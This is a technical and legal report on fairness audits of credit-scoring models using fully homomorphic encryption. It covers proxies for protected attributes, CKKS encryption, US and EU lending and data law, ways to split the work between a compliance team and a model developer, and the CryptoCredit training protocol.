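# Fairness audits under fully homomorphic encryption, split between a compliance team and a model developer

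## Testing a model for bias on data that must stay hidden

A fairness audit tests whether a model's decisions differ between groups, such as women and men or older and younger applicants, in ways that the law forbids. Someone has to know which group each person belongs to in order to run the test, but the model's developers are often not allowed to know. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows any computation to be run on data without decrypting them, so the developers can do the computing for the test without being able to read the records.

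Consumer lending is the usual example. *CryptoCredit* (De Castro, Chen and Polychroniadou, 2020) describes a lender with two teams. The compliance team judges whether the lender's methods respect anti-discrimination law and can see every field in the customer database. The developer, the machine-learning team that builds the model, sees only the fields that the compliance team releases. The compliance team never releases age, race or sex, because the law restricts decisions based on these characteristics, known as protected attributes.

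A model can infer protected attributes even when they are left out of its training data. In many parts of the United States, race and postcode correlate so closely that a model trained on postcodes may sort applicants by race. A permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute is called a proxy. The compliance team can withhold the postcode, which is an obvious proxy. Less obvious proxies take statistical skill to find, and the developer, who has most of that skill, cannot see the columns needed to find them.

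### Why the test needs the missing column

Leaving protected attributes out of the data is called fairness through unawareness. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes it as generally insufficient because other features can act as proxies for those attributes. Sharma's *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists surnames, occupations and postcodes as proxies, and notes that a proxy can be strong in one part of the data and weak elsewhere. Suppose a feature is "yes" for a few members of a group and "no" for everyone else. Its overall correlation with the group is low, but every "yes" identifies a member with certainty, and a flexible model can treat those few people differently. Language models can do something similar with cues in text. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) replaced race in a lending prompt with the name of the applicant's university, and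 concluded that the models could still infer race from such hints.

Excluding race and gender from a model can also cause errors. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans that a US online lending platform funded in 2019 using a model that excluded both. They reasoned that if a lender prices risk accurately, loans to every group should earn about the same return. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to women earned 9.1%, against 8.3% for men. This meant that women paid more than their risk warranted and Black borrowers paid less. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the auditors trained their own model on the same features. They traced the gaps in part to risk estimates that, without race and gender, were too high for women and too low for Black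 borrowers. Adding race and gender to the model would correct this error but break fair-lending law.

US law prohibits disparate treatment, which means deciding on the basis of a protected attribute, and some cases of disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule produces unequal results without adequate justification. The easiest way for a developer to avoid disparate treatment is never to see the attribute, but nobody can detect disparate impact without it.

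Encryption only helps if somebody holds the attribute. The platform in the loan audit did not hold race or gender, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names. Sharma shows that such estimates pull the measured share of a group in any subset of the data towards the population average, which makes a real proxy look weaker than it is. Companies that ask people directly may get few answers. LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for about 6% of its US members, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, and those members are self-selected.

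### Computing on encrypted numbers

An FHE scheme consists of four algorithms.

1. Key generation produces a public key, which encrypts, a secret key, which decrypts, and an evaluation key, which allows computation on encrypted values.
2. Encryption takes the public key and a readable value, the plaintext, and returns an encrypted value, the ciphertext.
3. Evaluation takes the evaluation key, a function and some ciphertexts, and returns a new ciphertext.
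4. Decryption takes the secret key and a ciphertext and returns the plaintext.

What makes the scheme homomorphic is that decrypting the output of the third step gives the function's value on the original data:

$$\text{Dec}(sk, \text{Eval}(evk, f, \text{Enc}(pk, m_1), \text{Enc}(pk, m_2))) = f(m_1, m_2)$$

In a toy version, the compliance team wants the developer to add 12 and 30 without learning either number. The team picks two secret random numbers below 1,000, such as 517 and 861, and adds one to each value to get 529 and 891. The developer receives only these two results, adds them, drops the thousands digit and returns 420. The team adds its two secret numbers in the same way to get 378, then subtracts this from 420 to get 42. A real scheme differs in almost every detail (this one has no public key, and its secret numbers can be used only once), but the division of labour is the same.

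The toy example also shows that multiplying two encrypted numbers is harder than multiplying one by a known number. If the developer triples 529, the compliance team can recover 36 by subtracting three times its secret number. But if the developer multiplies 529 by 891, the product contains terms such as 12 × 861, which mix hidden values with secret numbers, and the compliance team cannot subtract them without already knowing the data. Schemes that allow only addition and multiplication by known numbers are called additive homomorphic encryption. The Paillier scheme, which LinkedIn uses, is one of them.

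Whether additive encryption is enough for an audit depends on which values are encrypted. The number of approved women, for example, is the sum over all applicants of a flag (1 for a woman, 0 otherwise) times the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal). If only the flags are encrypted and the party computing the sum can read the decisions, additive encryption is enough. If the decisions are encrypted too, every term is a product of two ciphertexts, and the audit needs a scheme that can multiply them. Additive schemes also cannot divide or compare encrypted values. Osoba and colleagues worked around this at LinkedIn, for instance by totalling the numerator and denominator of a ratio separately.

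A fully homomorphic scheme can add and multiply ciphertexts as many times as a computation requires. A programmer can build any other operation from these two, though sometimes only approximately. Craig Gentry proposed the first plausible construction in 2009, according to *SoK*, a survey of privacy technologies (Oualha, 2025). CKKS, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, is the most important variant for machine learning. It works on real numbers, and decryption returns a value close to the true one. CKKS is on its way to becoming an international standard, and voting on the ISO draft, *Information security — Fully homomorphic encryption — Part 3*, closed in March 2026.

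Four properties of CKKS determine what an encrypted audit can do at reasonable cost.

Packing stores a list of numbers in one ciphertext, each in its own slot, so that a single addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses settings that fit 16,384 numbers in a ciphertext, enough to hold the age of every applicant in a fair-sized loan book.

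*Multiplicative depth* is the number of multiplications that a computation performs one after another. Computing the eighth power of a number by repeated squaring has depth three, since each squaring needs the result of the one before. Each multiplication in the sequence uses up one of a fixed supply of levels, and a ciphertext with no levels left cannot be multiplied again.

Encryption adds a small random error, called noise, to each value, because the scheme would be easy to break without it. The noise grows as the computation proceeds. In CKKS, it becomes part of the answer's rounding error, so a long computation loses precision.

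A *ciphertext refresh* restores most of the levels when they run out, so that the computation can continue. Cryptographers call it bootstrapping, but this report avoids that word because statisticians use it for an unrelated method of redrawing samples. In Kanpak and Unat's system, a refresh leaves 13 usable levels and takes about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) notes that noise in CKKS keeps growing through refreshes, whereas in TFHE, another scheme, a refresh resets it.

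### What the encryption guarantees

Cryptographers define the secrecy of such a scheme through a game. An adversary who has the public key and the evaluation key picks two messages, receives their encryptions in random order, and must tell which is which. The scheme has semantic security if no adversary with realistic computing power beats a coin toss by more than a negligible margin. An audit needs a definition this strict because a column for sex may contain only zeros and ones. If encrypting a one always gave the same ciphertext, anyone with the public key could encrypt a one and look for matches, so encryption must use fresh randomness each time.

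Semantic security limits what a ciphertext reveals to someone without the secret key, but it does not ensure that the result is correct. A developer who should return the number of approved women could evaluate a different function or model and still send back a valid ciphertext. NIST's *Fully-Homomorphic Encryption (FHE)*, a reference page from the US standards institute, treats this malleability as an essential feature, since no one could compute on ciphertexts without it. The general part of the draft international standard, ISO's *Information security — Fully homomorphic encryption — Part 1*, places verification of the computed function outside its scope.

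The definition also doesn't cover what people can infer from an answer once the holder of the secret key has decrypted it. An approval rate for a group with one member reveals the decision about that person. If two audits differ by a single applicant, subtracting one result from the other can reveal that applicant's decision too. With CKKS, the noise in a decrypted answer can also help an attacker recover the secret key.

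How much these gaps matter depends on how the parties behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can from what it sees. A malicious party may break the protocol, for example by returning false results. Semantic security defends well against a semi-honest developer, but against a malicious one it protects only the secrecy of the data, and a developer whose model is being audited has an obvious motive to falsify the result.

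Other techniques can fill some of the gaps or replace FHE. In secure multiparty computation (MPC), several parties compute a joint result by exchanging messages, without showing each other their inputs. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can convince another that a statement is true, such as "I ran the agreed function", without revealing anything else. Secure hardware is a processor with an isolated area that can hold decrypted data without letting even the machine's owner read it.

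### Two gaps between groups

Most audits reduce to comparing rates. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply for a loan.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 30 | 50 |
| Would repay | 40 | 60 |
| Would repay, and approved | 28 | 45 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, here 50% − 30%, or 20 percentage points. The equal-opportunity gap is the same difference among only the people who deserved a favourable decision, in this case the applicants who would repay. The lender approved 45 of the 60 men who would repay (75%) and 28 of the 40 women who would (70%), a gap of 5 percentage points.

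The same lender looks bad on one measure and tolerable on the other, and which one to use is disputed. Coots and colleagues object that unequal approval rates may simply reflect unequal creditworthiness. The equal-opportunity gap avoids this problem but requires knowing who would repay, which a lender never observes for the applicants it turned away. Some audits use a ratio instead of a difference. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) requires the lower approval rate to be at least *p* per cent of the higher one. In the example, the lower rate is 60% of the higher, so the lender would fail with *p* set at 80.

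### From trusted third parties to encryption

The first proposals for dealing with the missing column relied on trusting an outside party. In *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, Veale and Binns (2017) observed that organisations often lack the data they need to detect discrimination by proxy, and suggested that trusted third parties could store it. *Blind Justice*, which Veale co-wrote, described two problems with this. People must give their protected attributes to an outsider whose systems may be breached, and the developer must show that outsider its model.

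Kilbertus and colleagues replaced the outsider with MPC between a developer and a regulator, who takes the compliance team's role. Each applicant splits the protected attribute in two, much as in the toy addition above, by drawing a random number, sending it to the regulator, and sending the attribute minus that number to the developer. Either share alone is a meaningless random number. To certify a model, the regulator contributes the applicants' ordinary features and the developer contributes the model. The protocol combines these with the shares, and both sides learn whether the model meets the fairness condition. The regulator never sees the model, and only the applicant sees the attribute. Further protocols train a model under the fairness condition and let a refused applicant check that the decision matches the certified model.

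The experiments tested this with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on five public datasets and one synthetic one. Certifying a model took less than a second on a laptop. In a simulation of the protocol's limited-precision arithmetic, accuracy stayed within 4% of a standard method that works on readable data. The hardest case was COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset with seven protected attributes, one of which had only ten positive cases in the training data. As the fairness condition tightened, the classifier tended to give everyone in COMPAS a negative prediction.

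The privacy proof for training assumes that both parties are semi-honest and do not collude. Non-collusion matters because a developer and a regulator who pooled their shares could recover every applicant's attribute with one addition.

Two years later, *CryptoCredit* applied FHE to the problem and changed who can see the data. Its compliance team owns the data and reads all of it, and the encryption hides it only from the developer.

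## Deciding what each team may see and which side encrypts

In de Castro and colleagues' design, the developer never sees a protected attribute. Whether a lender needs such strict separation depends partly on the law, which has separate rules for asking about an attribute, using it and seeing it.

### What US credit law allows

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main US statute against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, applies it through rules called Regulation B. One of these, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, generally bars a lender from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Age is not on the list, so a lender may ask for it.

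The ban has large exceptions. For most loans secured on a home, the lender must ask for race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor its decisions. For an ordinary personal loan, the main exception is a self-test, in which a lender checks its own compliance with ECOA and must tell applicants that they need not answer. Mortgage lenders therefore usually hold the demographic data an audit needs, but personal-loan companies usually do not. This is why the platform that Coots and colleagues audited had to estimate race.

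A self-test can also give the lender a legal privilege, which stops government agencies and applicants from using the results to prove a violation of ECOA. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* rule excludes many encrypted audits from this privilege because it requires the test to create information that the lender could not have derived from its loan files. Surveying applicants or sending in fictitious ones qualifies, but a statistical analysis of existing loan files does not. If an audit only compares approval rates in past loans, encryption keeps the records from the developer, but the lender may still have to give the results to a court. To keep the privilege, a lender must also correct any likely violation it finds.

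These conditions affect who can act as the compliance team. A lender keeps the privilege if it shares the results with an outside auditor but loses it if it volunteers them to a government agency. The lender would probably also lose the privilege under the protocol of Kilbertus and colleagues, in which a regulator learns whether the model passes.

The rules cover the use of data as well as asking for it and disclosing it. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, a lender may not consider self-test data when it evaluates creditworthiness. A statistically sound scoring system may use age if it does not count old age against an applicant, but it may not use any other protected attribute. None of these provisions forbids a developer from looking at the data.

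Small-business lending has a stricter rule, the firewall, which generally bars employees who take part in credit decisions from seeing applicants' demographic data. If a lender decides that such an employee should have access and that a firewall is not feasible, it must notify the applicant. The CFPB kept the firewall when it narrowed the small-business rules in 2026, according to Moore & Van Allen's *CFPB scales back the small business credit data collection rule*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* gives 1 January 2028 as the date from which lenders must comply.

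Whether the firewall covers a model's developer is debatable. It applies to anyone "participating in a decision regarding the evaluation of a covered application", according to CustomsMobile's *§ 1002.108*, a December 2025 copy of the regulation. A developer may never handle an application but still builds the model that evaluates all of them.

For other consumer loans, whether to withhold protected attributes from the developer is largely the lender's choice. One reason to withhold them, according to De Castro and colleagues, is that the lender can then argue that the attributes did not influence the developer's choice of features, even unconsciously.

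### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

The April 2026 rule also removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Since 1977, the regulation had stated that Congress meant lenders to answer for their intentions and for the effects of their neutral policies. The CFPB now reads ECOA as covering only disparate treatment, because the statute lacks wording about effects, such as employment law's "otherwise adversely affect". Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

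The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. The CFPB's rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the agency. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued to overturn the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit.

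Lenders still have legal reasons to measure differences between groups. The Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. Some states, including New Jersey, have their own rules. ECOA still forbids a neutral-looking criterion if someone designed or applied it as a proxy to favour or harm a group. A lender that keeps a strong proxy after an audit finds it will have more trouble defending its intentions, although the finding alone doesn't prove intent.

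The change also makes it less certain that a lender may collect the data. Regulation B lets a lender ask about race to test its compliance with ECOA, but not to test its compliance with other laws. If ECOA no longer covers disparate impact, a lender that wants the data only to satisfy a state's disparate-impact rule may not be allowed to ask for it unless the state requires it. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still estimate their applicants' demographics to check compliance. The agency declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

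Critics of disparate-impact liability object that it pushes lenders to take race into account. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reported that the association makes this argument in its suit. The CFPB gave a similar reason for its own change. Encrypting the data does not answer the objection, because when a compliance team removes a feature that correlates with race for that reason, the lender has made a decision with race in mind, even if the developer never saw anyone's race.

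### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. A company in the EU can therefore measure a gap between women and men under the ordinary rules, but needs special permission to measure one between ethnic groups.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, supplies such a permission. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, a class that includes most systems for scoring people's creditworthiness. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It may process special-category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on these conditions:

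- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
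- The provider records why it needed the data.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, began with a European Commission proposal of November 2025 that would have widened this permission. The draft moved the permission to a new Article 4a, relaxed "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and extended it to deployers (the organisations that use an AI system) and to systems and models that are not high-risk. Parliament and the Council could amend the draft before adopting it, so a company should take the necessity test from the consolidated Act, not the proposal.

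The ban on access by other parties matters most for an encrypted audit. Whether a bank breaches it by sending encrypted ethnic data to an outside developer depends on whether ciphertexts are personal data for a company that lacks the key. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. An EU agency had sent written comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of the authors' names, and had kept the list that linked codes to people. The Court held that such data are personal data for the recipient only if the recipient has means that it could reasonably be expected to use to identify someone. The comments remained personal data for the agency, which held the list.

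By this reasoning, a developer that has ciphertexts but cannot obtain the key has a good argument that it holds no personal data. But the case concerned coded comments, not homomorphic encryption, so this extends the ruling. The argument also helps little within a single company. The GDPR places its main duties on the controller, which *The unfair side of Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (Calvi, Malgieri and Kotzinos, 2024) describes as the entity that determines the purposes and means of processing. If the compliance team and the developer work for the same bank, the bank is the controller and holds the key, so the records are personal data wherever they are stored.

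### Four ways to divide the work

An encrypted audit can take four forms, which differ in what each side brings and who can decrypt.

In **encrypted training**, the compliance team encrypts the training data and the developer trains a model on the ciphertexts, as in *CryptoCredit*. The developer returns an encrypted model, which only the compliance team can read. The developer learns the names of the features and which ones are protected. When the compliance team drops features that correlate with a protected attribute, the developer can see which ones were removed, and so learns something about the correlations in the data. De Castro and colleagues aim to protect only the compliance team's data and do not guarantee that the developer's methods stay secret.

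In one arrangement, the compliance team encrypts a set of test records, the developer runs a finished model on them, and the compliance team decrypts the scores. This suits records that the developer may not read. If the developer already holds the applicants' ordinary features, it can score them without encryption, and only the link between scores and groups needs protection. The decrypted scores can also reveal the developer's model. A logistic regression with 20 features has 21 parameters, and anyone who sees exact scores for 21 well-chosen records can calculate all 21.

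**Encrypted outcomes.** Here the developer encrypts the model's decisions, and the compliance team combines them with demographic data that the developer never receives. In LinkedIn's system, as Osoba and colleagues describe it, a product team acts as the developer and holds members' identities, scores and outcomes, while a Responsible AI team acts as the compliance team and holds the demographics. The Responsible AI team computes encrypted totals for each group, and the product team decrypts them. The side under audit therefore holds the secret key and sees the results first.

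A dishonest developer could abuse this arrangement to learn the protected attributes. Suppose it encrypts 1, 2, 4 and 8 as the "outcomes" of four applicants, and the total for women comes back as 10. Only 2 and 8 add to 10, so the second and fourth applicants are women. The same trick works on much longer lists, and a minimum group size does not prevent it. LinkedIn's design limits the damage because the Responsible AI team uses estimates and randomised survey answers, so the totals cannot reveal anyone's true answer with certainty.

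In a shared-key arrangement, the compliance team and the model developer each hold part of the secret key, so neither can decrypt alone. Both encrypt their inputs, and a third party does the computing. The third party cannot read anything, but it could return one person's encrypted record in place of an average, and the two teams would then decrypt that record together. Either team could do the computing instead, since neither can read the other's ciphertexts, so a third party mainly adds computing power and neutrality.

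Osoba and colleagues note that Airbnb and Meta already use outside parties in their fairness measurements, though with protections other than homomorphic encryption. Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, which measures differences in booking acceptance, makes each person's record indistinguishable from several others. Meta's system for advertising adds random noise to the totals.

| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who holds the model | Who holds the secret key | What each party learns | Whom each must trust |
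|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted training | Compliance team | Developer holds it encrypted; compliance team can read it | Compliance team | Compliance team: all the data and the trained model. Developer: feature names, which are protected, and roughly how many records there are | Compliance team trusts the developer to train as agreed. Developer trusts the compliance team with its methods |
| Encrypted test records | Compliance team | Developer | Compliance team | Compliance team: a score for each record. Developer: the format and rough number of records | Compliance team trusts the developer to run the real model. Developer trusts the compliance team not to reconstruct it |
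| Encrypted outcomes | Developer holds outcomes; compliance team holds demographics | Developer | Developer | Developer: group totals. Compliance team: the results that the developer reports | Compliance team trusts the developer to supply true outcomes and report true totals. Developer trusts the compliance team to compute correctly |
| Shared key | Each side holds its own | Developer | Split between the two sides | Both sides: the agreed result. Third party: the size of the inputs | Both sides trust the third party to compute the agreed function, and each other to supply true inputs |

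### Matching the arrangement to the constraint

A small-business lender that treats its developers as covered by the firewall has a reason to consider encrypted training. So does a lender that wants evidence that its developers could not have chosen features by race. That evidence is limited because the compliance team sees race and decides which features to remove. In a dispute over an intentional proxy, a court could consider what both the compliance team and the developer knew.

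Encrypted test records are useful when, for example, a bank wants to test a vendor's scoring model on its own customers, but the vendor refuses to hand over the model and the bank refuses to hand over the files. In the EU, the bank would have to decide whether sending the ciphertexts counts as giving another party access. It can avoid the question if the test works without sending special-category data. A credit model should not take ethnicity as an input, so the bank can keep that column and match it to the scores afterwards.

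The encrypted-outcomes design is the natural choice when demographic data must stay with the compliance team. The team never sends out an individual's protected attribute, even encrypted, which fits better with the AI Act's ban on access by other parties. However, the team depends on the developer to decrypt the results honestly.

A shared key makes sense when neither side would let the other hold the key alone, for example when a lender and an outside auditor expect a dispute. If the auditor is a government agency, a US lender also risks losing its self-test privilege.

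### When ordinary access controls are enough

Many audits need no encryption beyond what a company already uses to protect its files. If the compliance team may lawfully read all the data and the developer is willing to share the model, the compliance team can run the model itself and compare its results across groups in a spreadsheet. The developer doesn't need the protected attributes for this, and ordinary file permissions can block its access to them.

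The same reasoning applies to encrypted training inside one company. Since the compliance team in *CryptoCredit* can already read every record, it could ask the developer for the training program and run it on an isolated machine. The developer would then learn no more than it does from ciphertexts. De Castro and colleagues argue for sending the work out because the compliance team has limited computing resources. But an ordinary laptop can fit a regression to tens of thousands of readable records in seconds, and encryption makes the computation far heavier. They also cite the developer's expertise, but the developer could apply that by writing the program for the compliance team to run.

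Encryption can also make an audit worse, because an analyst who cannot look at the records may miss a mislabelled column or a group whose data are mostly blank. Calvi and colleagues ask whether privacy technologies might hinder the search for bias, and observe that few organisations besides large technology companies can afford them.

Access controls are also weak because administrators can usually override them, someone may copy a file, and a readable table of protected attributes still exists. At LinkedIn, where both teams work for the same company, Osoba and colleagues considered a simpler system that would have stored demographic estimates in a common location, with some random noise added and the files encrypted on disk. They rejected it because it meant either keeping sensitive data or analysing identifiable records in readable form. Encryption on disk protects a file only until someone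 opens it to compute with it. In their view, the risks of re-identification and later use for another purpose grow with how much data a company keeps and for how long. Their system therefore generates the estimates when a test needs them, encrypts them at once and deletes them afterwards.

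## Training a model on encrypted data for a compliance team

Encrypted training is slower than running the developer's program on an isolated machine, so whether it is worth using depends on what each team contributes. De Castro and colleagues describe a protocol for dividing the work on regression models. A regression model multiplies each feature by a weight, called a coefficient, and adds the results to get a score, so the finished model is a list of coefficients.

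The protocol looks for proxies by training one model without a protected attribute and another with it. If the coefficient for postcode changes markedly when race is added, the first model was probably using postcode as a stand-in for race.

### One round of the protocol

The compliance team generates the keys once, at the start. It keeps the secret key and sends the developer the evaluation key. At the beginning of each round, it encrypts the whole data set and sends it to the developer with two unencrypted lists of feature names, one of protected attributes and one of features the model is allowed to use.

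The developer first selects the columns it needs. If each column has its own ciphertexts, it ignores the others. If several columns share a ciphertext, it multiplies that ciphertext by a list of ones and zeros to zero out the unwanted slots. It then trains a candidate model for deployment, using only the permitted features. For each protected attribute, it trains one more model on the permitted features plus that attribute. With race, sex and age on the protected list, a round produces four models. The developer trains them all on ciphertexts and returns them without being able to read them.

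The compliance team decrypts the models and compares the candidate with each of the others, using a statistical test to check whether a coefficient has changed by more than chance would explain. It removes every permitted feature that fails the test. If none fails, it accepts the candidate and tells the developer to stop. Otherwise, it tells the developer to continue and starts another round with the shorter list of features.

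The loop must end because the list of permitted features is finite and every round except the last removes at least one. A lender that starts with 20 permitted features needs at most 21 rounds. With three protected attributes, that could require training 84 models, although a single round can remove several features.

The compliance team's algorithm, as de Castro and colleagues print it, restores the full list of permitted features at the start of every round. This would bring back features removed in earlier rounds, so a data set that failed the first round would fail every later one in the same way. A programmer would need to move this step before the loop, where the paper's explanation of why the protocol ends requires it to be.

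The compliance team can also merge a feature's categories instead of striking out the feature. In their experiment, de Castro and colleagues found that two of the seven categories of marital status tracked age, so they merged the seven into "married" and "unmarried". The loop still ends, because merging categories also leaves fewer columns.

### A message log with one protected attribute

Suppose a lender wants to keep age out of a model that may use income, debt and length of credit history. Older applicants tend to have longer credit histories, so length of credit history is a likely proxy for age. In this example, the first round removes that feature and the second finds no other proxies.

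| Message | Sender | Encrypted content | Readable content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compliance team | None | Evaluation key |
| **Round 1** | | | |
| 2 | Compliance team | All four columns | Protected: age. Permitted: income, debt, credit history |
| 3 | Developer | Model 1, trained on income, debt and credit history | None |
| 4 | Developer | Model 2, trained on the same features plus age | None |
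| 5 | Compliance team | None | "Continue" |
| **Round 2** | | | |
| 6 | Compliance team | The data set again | Protected: age. Permitted: income, debt |
| 7 | Developer | Model 3, trained on income and debt | None |
| 8 | Developer | Model 4, trained on income, debt and age | None |
| 9 | Compliance team | None | "Terminate" |

The compliance team keeps model 3 and no longer needs the other three. Credit history is on neither list in the second round. If the team moved it to the protected list, the developer would have to train an extra model in every later round. In the protocol, the team encrypts and sends the data again each round, but if the data have not changed, the developer could reuse the ciphertexts from message 2 with the new lists.

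The log does not include the messages exchanged if the compliance team handles ciphertext refreshes. De Castro and colleagues suggest this arrangement because refreshes took up most of the training time in their experiment. The developer sends a ciphertext that has run out of levels, and the compliance team decrypts it, encrypts the value again and sends it back. This would remove almost all the time spent on refreshes, but the compliance team would have to stay online throughout training.

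### Why the team encrypts permitted features too

The protocol encrypts every column from the start, even though income and debt are not protected attributes and the developer could compute on readable numbers much faster. This is because the compliance team does not yet know which permitted features will turn out to be proxies. If it had sent credit histories in readable form, the developer would have seen all of them before the test showed that they tracked age, and removing the feature afterwards would not undo the disclosure.

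De Castro and colleagues give a short security argument, which they describe as informal. They argue that the developer receives information about the values in the data only as ciphertexts, and that semantic security prevents the developer from learning anything from them.

A developer that follows the protocol still learns something about the data set as a whole, though very little about any one person. It can read the list of permitted features in message 6 and the instructions to continue or terminate, all of which the compliance team worked out from the data.

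### What each team learns

The developer learns the feature names, which ones are protected, and roughly how many records there are. It also learns how many rounds the compliance team needed and which features the team removed, and therefore which ones act as proxies.

In the example, the developer can compare messages 2 and 6 and conclude that credit history is a proxy for age among this lender's customers. It does not learn whether older customers have longer or shorter histories, though it could guess. With several protected attributes, the compliance team pools the struck-out features into one set, so the developer cannot be sure which attribute each feature is a proxy for. Even so, the lender could no longer say that its developer knew nothing about proxies when it built the next model.

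A dishonest developer could learn much more. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) studies a similar division between a developer and a compliance team. The developer submits models, and the compliance team replies with the demographic parity gap of each. If a model approves only one applicant, the developer can tell that person's group from the sign of the gap. A less conspicuous method is to submit two ordinary models that differ in their decision on one person and compare the two gaps. The developer can repeat this for each person to work out everyone's group.

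The compliance team in *CryptoCredit* returns a list of features instead of a gap, but a malicious developer could exploit that as well. Suppose sex is a protected attribute, coded 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The developer sends the same encrypted model twice, but in the second copy it adds a large multiple of the first applicant's encrypted sex to the coefficient for postcode. The compliance team then strikes out postcode only if the first applicant is a woman. Each permitted feature could reveal one person's sex this way. Semantic security does not prevent the attack, because the developer learns the applicant's sex from the compliance team's reply. Shuffling the records before encryption would make it harder to target a particular person, and the compliance team could expose the fraud by retraining one of the models on its readable data.

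The compliance team learns every coefficient of every model, including the rejected ones, because the protocol offers the developer no secrecy (cryptographers would say it lacks circuit privacy). The training method is less exposed, because the compliance team receives only its results. But if the compliance team also refreshes the ciphertexts, it can read the partly trained models and infer a good deal about the method. This exposure matters little between two teams at the same bank, but an outside vendor would be giving away its product.

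### Training without seeing the data

The compliance team has to prepare the data before training because only it can read the data. In de Castro and colleagues' experiment, preparation meant dropping incomplete records and turning 11 features into 87 numeric columns. A developer would normally notice if some applicants had given their monthly income and others their annual income, but it cannot see this in ciphertexts.

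Training itself can also go wrong without the developer noticing. Logistic regression turns a score into a probability with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, which FHE can only approximate. The developer uses a polynomial that stays close to the curve over a limited range. Han, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Logistic Regression on Homomorphic Encrypted Data at Scale*, give this example for scores $x$ between −8 and 8:

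$$0.5 + 0.15x - 0.0015x^3$$

At a score of 8, the polynomial gives a probability of 0.93, close enough to the true value of almost 1. At a score of 20, it gives −8.5. If that applicant did repay, the training procedure treats the result as a huge underestimate and adjusts the model's coefficients to raise the score. The higher score makes the next error larger, and the coefficients can grow without limit.

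A developer working on readable data would see a value leave the range, widen the range and start again. In *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer working on ciphertexts cannot tell when this has happened. They found that even a slightly too narrow range could make training fail. In one test on images of handwritten digits, a standard method failed after ten steps because its approximation of the square root was valid only from 0 to 10.

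They add a penalty that rises steeply as the coefficients grow. This keeps the scores within limits that the developer can calculate in advance, so the developer can choose the polynomial and other settings without seeing the data. The proof covers logistic regression and similar models but not neural networks in general.

The developer also has to decide when to stop training. Training repeats the same adjustment over many steps, and a developer normally watches the accuracy and stops when it levels off. Han and colleagues could not do this when they trained a model on encrypted records of 422,108 people from the Korea Credit Bureau, a credit reporting agency. They had to fix the number of steps beforehand, so they asked the bureau for a rough figure and used 200. They suggest that the data owner could instead decrypt the model every 100 steps or so and decide whether to continue.

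The bureau decrypted the model and tested it on another 844,217 people. It separated people above and below a credit-rating threshold almost as well as a model that the bureau had trained on readable data with the same algorithm, scoring 50.84 against 51.99 on a standard measure of separation. The bureau also confirmed that the decrypted model gave sensible weight to missed payments, loans and credit cards. Training on encrypted data can therefore work with real credit data, but the developer relied on the data owner to decide how long to train and to judge the result.

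Programming errors are hard to find for the same reason. At LinkedIn, Osoba and colleagues had to translate a fairness measure into encrypted arithmetic, and a mistake could have corrupted the results unnoticed. They created artificial data with known answers and checked that the encrypted calculation reproduced them. Testing the system took at least ten times the resources needed to test a comparable one run by a single party. A developer in *CryptoCredit* could also use artificial data to find errors in its program, but not faults in the real records.

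### How much work the developer takes over

De Castro and colleagues want the compliance team to need as little machine-learning expertise as possible. But the team still has to prepare the columns, run the statistical test, decide what to do about each proxy and judge whether the model is accurate enough. The developer chooses the training algorithm and its settings. The developer also selects from the permitted features, knowing only their names, but the next step of the protocol, as printed, uses all the permitted features for training, including those the developer didn't select.

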